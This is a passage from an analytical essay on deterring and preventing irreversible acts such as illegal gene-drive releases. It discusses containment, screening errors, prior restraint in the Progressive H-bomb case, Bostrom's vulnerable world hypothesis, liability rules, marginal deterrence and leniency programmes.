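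The historical evidence is suggestive at best. In all nine failed threats that Onishi studied, the defector believed either that the other side would not fight or that the defector itself could withstand a fight. Argentina, for example, doubted that Britain could mount a military operation thousands of miles from home. Onishi argues that less optimistic governments would probably not have acted. This is consistent with deterrence by denial, but the study includes no governments that held back, so it cannot measure how often governments do so.

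People may also carry out an act differently if they know it can be contained. Someone who knows that the authorities have a stock of blocking mosquitoes might release a gene drive in twenty places instead of one, much as New Zealand's farmers hurried to spread the rabbit virus. An enforcer should therefore test a response plan against an opponent who knows the plan.

### The carelessness objection

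People may also take more risks if they expect someone else to clean up. A laboratory might spend less on locks, and a regulator might approve a release it would otherwise refuse. D'Amato and colleagues suggest that blocking strains could be part of plans to limit risks after a gene drive is released. That is a sensible use, but a regulator could easily give too much weight to success in cage experiments.

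Evidence from other fields is mixed. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance was associated with more banking crises, especially where institutions were weak. Insured depositors have less reason to watch their bank, and the bank's owners do not bear all the losses.

Christine Merk and colleagues found no such carelessness in an experiment on geoengineering. They let more than 600 Germans choose between keeping money and spending it on reducing carbon emissions. People who had first read about cooling the planet with sulphate particles spent more than the others, perhaps because the idea of spraying the sky made climate change seem more serious. Neither study concerns illegal releases or the people who regulate them, and an experiment with small sums may not predict how governments behave.

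Carelessness cancels the benefit of containment only if it makes the act sufficiently more common. If containment works with probability k, the number of uncontained acts rises only if the number of acts grows by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − k)

A response that works 80% of the time is worth having unless it makes releases more than five times as common. One that works 20% of the time is harmful if it increases releases by more than 25%, so a response is most dangerous when it is unreliable but everybody trusts it.

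This creates a difficulty, because a response deters people only if they believe in it. The enforcer can publicise the response while holding laboratories to the safety standards they would face without it. Laboratories should also pay for any response their accidents make necessary, at least as far as they can afford it.

### What to prepare

An enforcer who wants to keep the option of containment needs to arrange four things before the act.

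1. Monitoring that can find the problem while it is small. If 1% of the mosquitoes in an area carry a gene drive, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% carry it, the sample has to be about 3,000.
2. A response stock that is ready to use, such as poison bait, trained divers or a living colony of blocking mosquitoes. In the large cage, the gene drive alone made the population sterile in 88 days, so a stock that took three months to breed would have arrived too late. An enforcer must guard a living stock carefully, since releasing it is also hard to undo.
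3. Authority to act quickly. When divers found an invasive mussel in Darwin, Australia, in 1999, officials quarantined the affected marinas and poisoned the water within weeks, and the mussel was eradicated. A law should name the person who can order such measures, limit how long the powers last and say who pays for the damage.
4. A rule for when to stop trying. Suppose there is a 12% chance that some animals survived an eradication, and each yearly search would find them 70% of the time. After two searches that find nothing, the chance that any remain is about 1%. Even then the team should keep watching, because people on Lord Howe Island found two rats in 2021, more than a year after the last sighting. The rule should also cover failure. If another year's work would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, and success would prevent $1 billion in damage, that year is worth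 up to $50 million, however much the team has already spent. If it would cost more, the money should go towards slowing the spread or compensating the people it harms.

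## Limiting the errors and abuses of prevention

Unlike a prison sentence, which follows a conviction, licences, searches and locked storage mostly burden people who would never have broken the rules, because enforcers have to act before knowing who would. Prevention can also stop people from disobeying a rule that turns out to be wrong, whereas a threat of punishment still lets them disobey and risk the penalty.

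### A test that is 99% accurate

Suppose one person in 100,000 would commit an irreversible defection, and a screening test correctly classifies 99% of defectors and 99% of innocent people. Among 100,000 people, the test will almost certainly flag the one defector. It will also flag 1% of the other 99,999, or about 1,000 innocent people. A flagged person therefore has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a defector.

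In a country of 50 million people, the test would flag about 500,000 innocent people and still miss five of the 500 defectors, one of whom might be enough to carry out an irreversible act.

A second test of the same accuracy would cut the number of innocent people flagged for each defector from 1,000 to about 10, if the two tests make independent errors. They may not, since both could flag an innocent biologist who works alone at night and quarrels with colleagues.

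Testing fewer people can help just as much. If the enforcer tests only people who apply to keep gene-drive mosquitoes, and one in 1,000 of them would release the insects illegally, a single test flags about 10 innocent applicants for each defector.

The harm also depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) cites testimony that American police arrest about 1% of the drivers they stop at sobriety checkpoints. The Supreme Court accepted these checkpoints in 1990, partly because the stops impose so little on the other 99%. Giving 1,000 biologists an extra interview may be justified if it finds one defector, but imprisoning each of them for ten years would add up to 10,000 years of wrongful imprisonment.

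### Banning publication or punishing it afterwards

American courts are especially wary of prevention when it restricts speech. CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* records that in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court called later punishment "the appropriate remedy" for abuses of press freedom. A government seeking a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, must overcome a heavy presumption against it.

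Censors have to guess at effects that a later court can examine, and they tend to have wide discretion. *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process* (Mayton, 1982) describes a film censor in Memphis who banned scenes of train robberies, apparently because he had once been robbed on a train.

Mayton nevertheless thinks the courts are wrong to treat their own injunctions like censorship. A judge who issues an injunction hears both sides first and restrains only the people in that case, while the threat of later punishment can silence many others. James Madison, who drafted the First Amendment, thought it a "mockery" to forbid advance censorship but let the government punish the same words afterwards. Similarly, a scientist might prefer a clear ruling before an experiment to the risk of prison under a vague law against dangerous research.

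### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the US Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said all the information came from public sources. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

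In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement. But only five countries had the bomb, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", because a later court could correct a mistaken ban but could not undo a nuclear war that publication might contribute to.

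This argument is reasonable, but it can justify too much. Suppose that wrongly allowing an act would be R times as bad as wrongly blocking it. To minimise the expected harm, a judge should block the act whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds

1 / (1 + R)

If R is a million, a one in a million chance of harm is enough to justify a ban, so a judge could ban many physics textbooks. An altruist who thinks that billions of lives are at stake can dismiss any penalty with similar arithmetic. An enforcer therefore needs evidence that the harm is likely, as well as a description of how terrible it would be. Warren looked for such evidence, and he also found that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

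His order restrained only the magazine, and other people knew the same things. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, describes how the secret came out. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator.

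A small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed Hansen's letter on Sunday 16 September. The government dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and a student newspaper in Berkeley the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

*The H-Bomb Case* puts the restraint at six months and nineteen days. The court case probably brought the article far more readers. There is no public evidence that any country used the article to build a bomb, though that does not prove that Warren misjudged the risk in March. The order failed because too many people already had the design knowledge or could work it out, which is why attempts to deny people such knowledge usually fail.

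### Making a crime impossible

Rich examines the "impossibility structure", a more thorough kind of prevention in which the government makes a crime practically impossible for everyone, without finding that any particular person is dangerous. One example would be a sensor in every new car that stops any drunk person from driving, as opposed to a breath test that locks the ignition of a convicted drunk driver's car.

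Such a measure sends nobody to prison, and the police do not have to choose whom to investigate, so they have less opportunity to act on prejudice. But Rich also lists several drawbacks, some of which are more serious when the act is irreversible.

It is hard to build a machine that allows justified exceptions. A court can excuse a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital, but a speed limiter will slow the car anyway. The government could add an emergency override, but other drivers would misuse it. Similarly, the locked building that keeps gene-drive mosquitoes from escaping may also hold the blocking strain that a response team urgently needs.

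Preventing people from breaking a law also removes a way to challenge it. Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving under its ban on interracial marriage, and their appeal led the Supreme Court to strike the ban down in 1967. If nobody can break a law, there are no convictions to appeal. People may not even realise that the government has taken a choice away from them. A legislature can keep a way to challenge the law by letting anyone who is refused a licence sue.

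No barrier is perfect. Once a crime becomes rare, the police may stop looking for it, and the few people determined enough to get past the barrier then face little risk of punishment. So a government that locks up dangerous organisms still has to investigate thefts of them.

In a 2012 op-ed, which Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* summarises, Rich concluded that perfect prevention is acceptable for strict-liability crimes, where a prosecutor need not prove intent. He thought that it would threaten freedom of thought if used against most other crimes. An enforcer can often reduce this risk by relying on rules that apply regardless of intent, such as a ban on keeping gene-drive mosquitoes without a licence. Nobody then has to judge what the keeper is thinking.

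### Punishment uses people too

Punishment also has a moral problem. A court that imprisons one person to deter others makes the prisoner suffer to prevent other people's crimes, for which the prisoner is not responsible. In *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment*, Bronsther (2018) calls this the "Means Problem" because it seems to break Kant's rule against using people merely as a means.

A utilitarian can justify punishment by saying that the suffering prevents something worse, but the same reasoning would allow a court to punish an innocent person if that deterred enough crime. A retributivist can say that offenders deserve to suffer and that deterrence is a welcome side effect, but the sentence they deserve may not deter enough people.

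Bronsther argues that everyone relies on other people to obey the law, and each offender makes that reliance less safe. The state may therefore use offenders to deter future crime, as a way of repairing the damage they did. It may also use them to defend society if they are still committed to crime.

These answers are weaker when an act can happen only once, because punishing the offender repairs little unless it strengthens respect for other restraints. But the principle behind the objection also counts against acting on predictions. The 1,000 innocent people the test flags are not responsible for the threat either, and imprisoning them would be harder to justify than imprisoning an offender. Locks and licences are easier to justify because they inconvenience people without making an example of anyone.

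### Watching everyone

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that new technology might make far more intrusive prevention necessary. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is roughly that, if technology keeps advancing, some invention will probably make it possible to devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at stopping people. In one imagined case, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. No government could take these materials away from everyone, and some people would not fear any penalty. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city regardless of the consequences, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

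Bostrom concludes that civilisation could survive such an invention only if preventive policing intercepted nearly every attempt. In his deliberately Orwellian illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. Because it would take years to build and somebody could publish a dangerous method overnight, governments might have to build it early and leave it mostly switched off.

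False alarms would be a serious problem even with excellent software. If the software wrongly flagged each of eight billion people just once every ten years, officers would have to deal with more than two million false alarms a day.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online critique, argues against Bostrom that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep advancing. The first point weakens his case less than it might seem, because even if only one person in 100 million wanted to, that would be 80 people worldwide. The second is stronger where governments can still stop a technology's development.

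The most serious objection is that whoever controls the system could use it to take power permanently. Suppose surveillance reduces the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%, but creates a 0.1% yearly risk that someone seizes power and can never be removed. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk rises slightly, to 0.11%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

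Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not claim that the benefits outweigh it. One proposed safeguard is a system that works only if several independent bodies agree. This safeguard would fail if one group gained control of them all, which would be easier for a group that could already watch the others. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

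Bostrom's more modest proposals include tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories. Where an irreversible act still requires something scarce, such measures could provide much of the protection that watching everyone would.

### When disobedience is right

A government that could stop every forbidden act would stop some very good ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives several examples of people who were right to act without permission, and Harriet Tubman is perhaps the best. She escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back about 13 times between 1850 and 1860, leading some 70 people to freedom in defiance of state and federal law. With Bostrom's tags, the authorities could have caught her on the first trip, years before Maryland abolished slavery in 1864.

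Tubman's case does not show that people should ignore the unilateralist's curse. One reader of the essay points out that the curse concerns people who share the same goals and disagree because of honest mistakes. Slaveholders were protecting their own interests, so Tubman had no reason to treat their opposition as evidence that she was wrong. She also helped particular people who wanted to leave, and a rescue, unlike an altered mosquito, does not spread by itself.

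Another reader suggests a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A biologist would be free to argue in public that a gene drive is safe and that the regulator is foolish, but not to release the gene drive. This works well when the authorities are merely mistaken. It would have been useless in Maryland, where enslaved people had no vote and no court that would free them. That is a good reason to limit perfect prevention to a very small class of acts.

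### Safeguards and how they fail

The simplest protection is a narrow law that lists the few materials or acts it covers, such as living colonies of gene-drive insects. But officials can stretch a definition. The Atomic Energy Act restricted "all data" on the design of atomic weapons, and in the *Progressive* case the government argued that even public facts could become secret when someone combined them. Equipment can also acquire new uses. Rich warns that a device fitted to stop cars from speeding could easily house a location tracker, and that officials and companies would press for the data.

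An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a power. England's system of licensing printers ended in the 1690s, as Mayton recounts, when the House of Commons refused to renew it. But legislatures can renew powers out of habit or fear. Several surveillance powers in America's Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending them, and some lasted until 2020. The opposite danger with an irreversible act is that a patient defector can wait for the restraint to lapse. An enforcer could let the intrusive powers expire but keep the ban in force until someone votes to lift it.

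Independent reviewers can check the enforcer's claims, if they have the expertise and the information. Warren decided against appointing his own experts because he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions. He offered a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer to mediate, but the parties did not settle. Reviewers may also lean towards prevention, because everyone would notice if they allowed a disaster, while few people would hear about a good project they blocked. One remedy is to publish the number of refusals and re-examine a random sample of them each year.

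People who do not know why they lost can make little use of a right of appeal. When *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift the order, officials classified his ruling, so the magazine's staff could not read it. By September the case had cost the magazine $150,000. For automated systems, Rich recommends recording how each decision was made and giving people a real chance to challenge the technology. Appeals also need a deadline, because otherwise the enforcer can win by delaying.

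The last safeguard is a lawful way to seek permission for the forbidden act. It gives sincere people a reason to wait, but only if they believe they might get permission. In New Zealand, an official application for the rabbit virus failed, and some farmers spread it anyway.

A panel that is too generous will approve harmful proposals. If it wrongly approves 5% of them, and the outcome of each application is independent, an applicant who proposes the same harmful release 14 times is more likely than not to get it approved. The panel should therefore require new evidence before it hears a proposal again. Countries that share the risk would also need to decide together, or an applicant could go from one regulator to the next until the most optimistic one agreed.

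## Combining sanctions and prevention

The more people prevention covers, the more innocent people it burdens, so an enforcer has good reason to rely partly on the threat of punishment. Prevention and punishment often strengthen each other. Suppose a lock defeats 99% of attempts to open it. A thief who can make 100 attempts without any risk has about a 63% chance of getting in. If each failed attempt carries a 50% chance of arrest, the thief's chance of getting in falls to about 2%. Licensing also makes punishment easier, because a regulator that knows who keeps gene-drive mosquitoes has a short list of suspects after a release.

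Sanctions and prevention can also interfere with each other. Heavy penalties make people secretive, as they did New Zealand's farmers, which leaves inspectors less time to notice a project. Regulation can also weaken liability if a company can escape a lawsuit by showing that it followed the rules, but most courts do not allow this. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) explain in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that most American courts treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself, but a company that obeyed the rule may still have to pay damages. Most European legal systems reach a similar result.

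### A minimum standard alongside liability

Economists used to treat liability and regulation mainly as alternatives. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed why a government might want both. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if a court decides that it took too little care. The firm has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will demand, so it minimises

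C(x) + R(x)·A(x)

where x is its level of precaution, C the cost of that precaution, A the expected harm, and R the probability that the court will find x inadequate. The best choice for society minimises C(x) + A(x).

Suppose a laboratory can spend $2 million on safety, which leaves an expected harm of $10 million, or $6 million, which leaves $5 million. Spending $6 million is better for society because the total cost is $11 million instead of $12 million. If the laboratory knew that the court would require $6 million, it would spend that much. But suppose it sees a 55% chance that the court would find spending $2 million negligent, and a 45% chance that it would find even $6 million negligent. Including expected damages, spending $2 million would cost the laboratory $7.5 million and spending $6 million would cost it $8.25 million, so it spends $2 million.

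A little uncertainty can have the opposite effect. A laboratory that is almost sure what the court will require may spend slightly more than that to be safe. Kolstad and colleagues expect the greatest uncertainty with new technologies, such as genetic engineering in the 1980s, and the least with familiar harms such as car accidents.

In one model, a legal minimum level of precaution always makes firms more careful, because they know that no court will accept less. This helps if firms would otherwise have taken too little precaution and makes matters worse if they would have taken too much. Where a minimum helps, it should usually be set below the ideal level, since fear of liability will lead firms to do more than the minimum requires.

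In the model, firms are indifferent to risk and can pay any damages, victims sue, and the regulator enforces its minimum perfectly. The economist Patrick Schmitz objected that a regulator this capable could require the ideal level, making liability unnecessary.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci reach a similar conclusion for firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a firm has $50 million in assets and could cause a disaster that does far more damage than that. The chance of disaster is 10% if the firm spends nothing on safety and 6% if it spends $4 million. If it spends $6 million, no court will find it negligent. On average, spending nothing costs the firm $5 million, spending $4 million costs $7 million, and spending $6 million costs $6 million. The firm therefore spends nothing. If a regulator requires it to spend at least $4 million, its cheapest choice is to spend $6 million.

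Both arguments assume that a court can make the firm pay something. Kolstad and colleagues accept that if nobody could sue successfully, regulation should work alone and require the full ideal level. An enforcer should likewise rely on full prevention alone when an act would put the actor beyond punishment.

### Leaving a reason to stop

The penalty for preparing an act should be lighter than the penalty for finishing it, so that someone who has started still has a reason to stop. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, called this incentive marginal deterrence. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. The idea goes back at least to Montesquieu, whom Miceli (2016) quotes in *On proportionality of punishments and the economic theory of crime* as complaining in 1748 that highwaymen who only robbed received the same punishment as those who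 also murdered.

Suppose that breeding gene-drive mosquitoes without a licence carries ten years in prison and a 50% chance of conviction, while releasing them carries 20 years and a 60% chance. The expected sentences are five years and 12 years, so a breeder who releases the insects adds seven expected years. If the legislature doubles the sentence for breeding, releasing them adds only two. If it keeps the lower sentence and gives immunity to anyone who surrenders the insects, releasing them instead of surrendering them adds 12.

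Immunity may make people more willing to start, because they can stop without a penalty. An enforcer can reduce this problem by withdrawing the offer of immunity once investigators have identified the person. Lighter sentences for preparation also do less to discourage people from starting. For an irreversible act, though, it is usually worth accepting that a few more people will start if this stops more of them from finishing.

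Miceli points out that the authorities can make the expected penalty rise with the harm by putting more effort into catching people who commit worse crimes, as well as by giving them harsher sentences. The extra effort would not influence a breeder who believes the police are already on the way, since only the difference in sentences would still matter.

The worst case is an act that lets the actor escape once it is complete. For example, members of a settlement expedition might face ten years in prison if the police caught them before the launch, but no punishment after it. The penalty for preparing would give them a reason to hurry. Granting immunity to members who stopped would remove that reason, but someone would still have to guard the launch site.

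### Immunity and rewards for informants

Governments have used immunity most systematically against cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. A leniency programme reduces or cancels the fine of a member that reports the cartel. The first to report usually benefits most, so even a firm that would prefer to stay silent has to worry that another will confess first.

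In *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs*, Borrell, García and colleagues (2022) measured how leniency programmes affected cartel duration by comparing cartels punished by the European Commission with those punished by Spain's competition authority. Because the European Union introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain in 2008, they could separate the programmes' effect from other changes over time. Duration roughly doubled among uncovered cartels that already existed when a programme began, and roughly halved among those that formed under it.

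Economic theory predicts the first result, even though it looks like a failure. A new programme causes the weakest cartels to break up at once, so those left to be found are unusually durable. Later, cartels in general do not last as long. Average fines per firm also rose substantially, even though the informers paid less or nothing.

Earlier studies had produced mixed results, and researchers cannot observe the cartels that remain secret. Borrell and colleagues could not tell whether leniency makes the most stable of these cartels even more stable. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019) found in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* that the programmes reduced firms' profit margins but led to more mergers, which harmed the firms' customers. This is displacement, as some firms merged instead of colluding. Žaldokas argues in *How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?*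 that governments should combine leniency with strict reviews of mergers.

A cartel does its harm over years, so a late confession is still useful. With an irreversible act, a confession helps mainly if it comes before the act is completed. If a project needs ten people and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it in time, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Offering leniency for confessions is useless against someone working alone, and probably weak against a close group whose members trust each other and do not fear prison.

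Cash rewards can attract informants who have done nothing wrong and so have no use for immunity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. A reward for preventing an irreversible act would need separate funding, because there may be no fine to share. Several scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies, and an official ready to receive reports might have helped as much as a reward.

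### When a fine becomes a price

A small penalty can weaken a restraint that people already observed for other reasons. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who arrived late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. The other four charged nothing.

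Late arrivals at the centres with fines rose from an average of eight a week to about 16. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but late arrivals averaged about 19 a week over the next four weeks. At the centres without fines, the average fell slightly, from ten a week to about eight.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed how parents understood the situation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might have excluded their child. The fine led them to believe that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They may also have begun to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than a favour.

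The study covered only ten centres and tested one fine, which was very small compared with the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have made every parent punctual. A better-designed penalty appears to have worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late arrivals fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town introduced all these features together, nobody can say which mattered most.

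A small fine is unlikely to either deter or encourage someone who would go to prison for a cause. The danger is greater with a company that would otherwise have respected a restraint, because it may see a penalty of $1 million a day as the price of permission. Losing its licence is harder to see that way, because the company could not legally continue without it.

### The combined calculation

The earlier model, in which people carry out a harmful act if their estimate of its value exceeds the expected penalty, can also show how much a penalty and capability denial achieve together. Suppose that 1,000 people are capable of the act, and that denial would leave only ten. The chance that at least one person acts is:

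| Assumption | Neither measure | Penalty of 2 | Denial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal errors | Nearly 100% | 74% | 82% | 1.3% |
| Half of the variance shared | 96% | 17% | 54% | 1.1% |
| Fat-tailed errors | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 61% | 6.7% |
| One capable person ignores the penalty | Nearly 100% | 78% | 82% | 17% |

The first row shows why two measures that look inadequate separately can work well together. Without either, about 159 of the 1,000 people would act. The penalty alone reduces that to an average of 1.4, and denial alone to 1.6, so in both cases someone will probably act. Together they reduce the average to about 0.013, because the penalty makes each person about 117 times less likely to act and denial divides the number of people by 100.

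Shared errors make denial less important. If the errors were entirely shared, the penalty alone would reduce the chance to 0.13%, and denial would add nothing.

With fat tails, the penalty hardly reduces the chance that someone acts while 1,000 people are able to. Even with both measures, the enforcer would need a much heavier penalty, or would have to leave only one person able to act, to get that chance below 1%.

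The last row assumes that the person who ignores the penalty is among the ten who keep the capability, because a determined person will try hard to keep access. If denial left a random ten, that person would be unlikely to be among them, and the combined chance would be only about 1.5%. Denial also makes it easier to look for the person whom punishment would not deter, because an enforcer can interview ten people much more carefully than 1,000.

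The calculation also assumes that the ten are otherwise typical. The penalty may work better than the table suggests if they are licensed professionals with careers to lose, but it will probably work worse if they are the people who got around the controls.

### Matching the instruments to the act

The choice of main instrument depends mostly on whether anyone could interrupt the act and whether the actor has something to lose.

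| Act and actor | Main instrument | Supporting instrument | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose accidents would cause harm it can pay for | Liability | A minimum safety standard | The company moves the work to a subsidiary with few assets |
| Company that expects its project to give it a permanent lead | Approval before each dangerous step | Loss of its licence, rewards for employees who report violations | The company pays its fines and carries on |
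| Government that needs foreign trade or protection and would take years to build a weapon | Sanctions that end when it complies | Inspections and export controls | Inspectors lose access, or sanctions continue after it complies |
| Scientist who expects acclaim for a secret experiment | Licences for the key material | Refusal to publish or fund the work, a safe way for colleagues to report it | Colleagues know about the experiment and tell nobody |
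| Altruist who would go to prison for releasing a self-spreading organism | Control of every living colony | A fair way to seek permission, a stock of organisms that could halt the spread | Insects go missing, or applicants give up on the regulator |
| Person in a crisis who works with dangerous equipment | Loss of access to the equipment | Medical care | A doctor knows of the danger but the employer does not |
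| Group that wants to launch self-copying probes | Control of launch sites and equipment | Penalties for building a probe, immunity for members who stop | Someone builds a launcher at a site nobody inspects |
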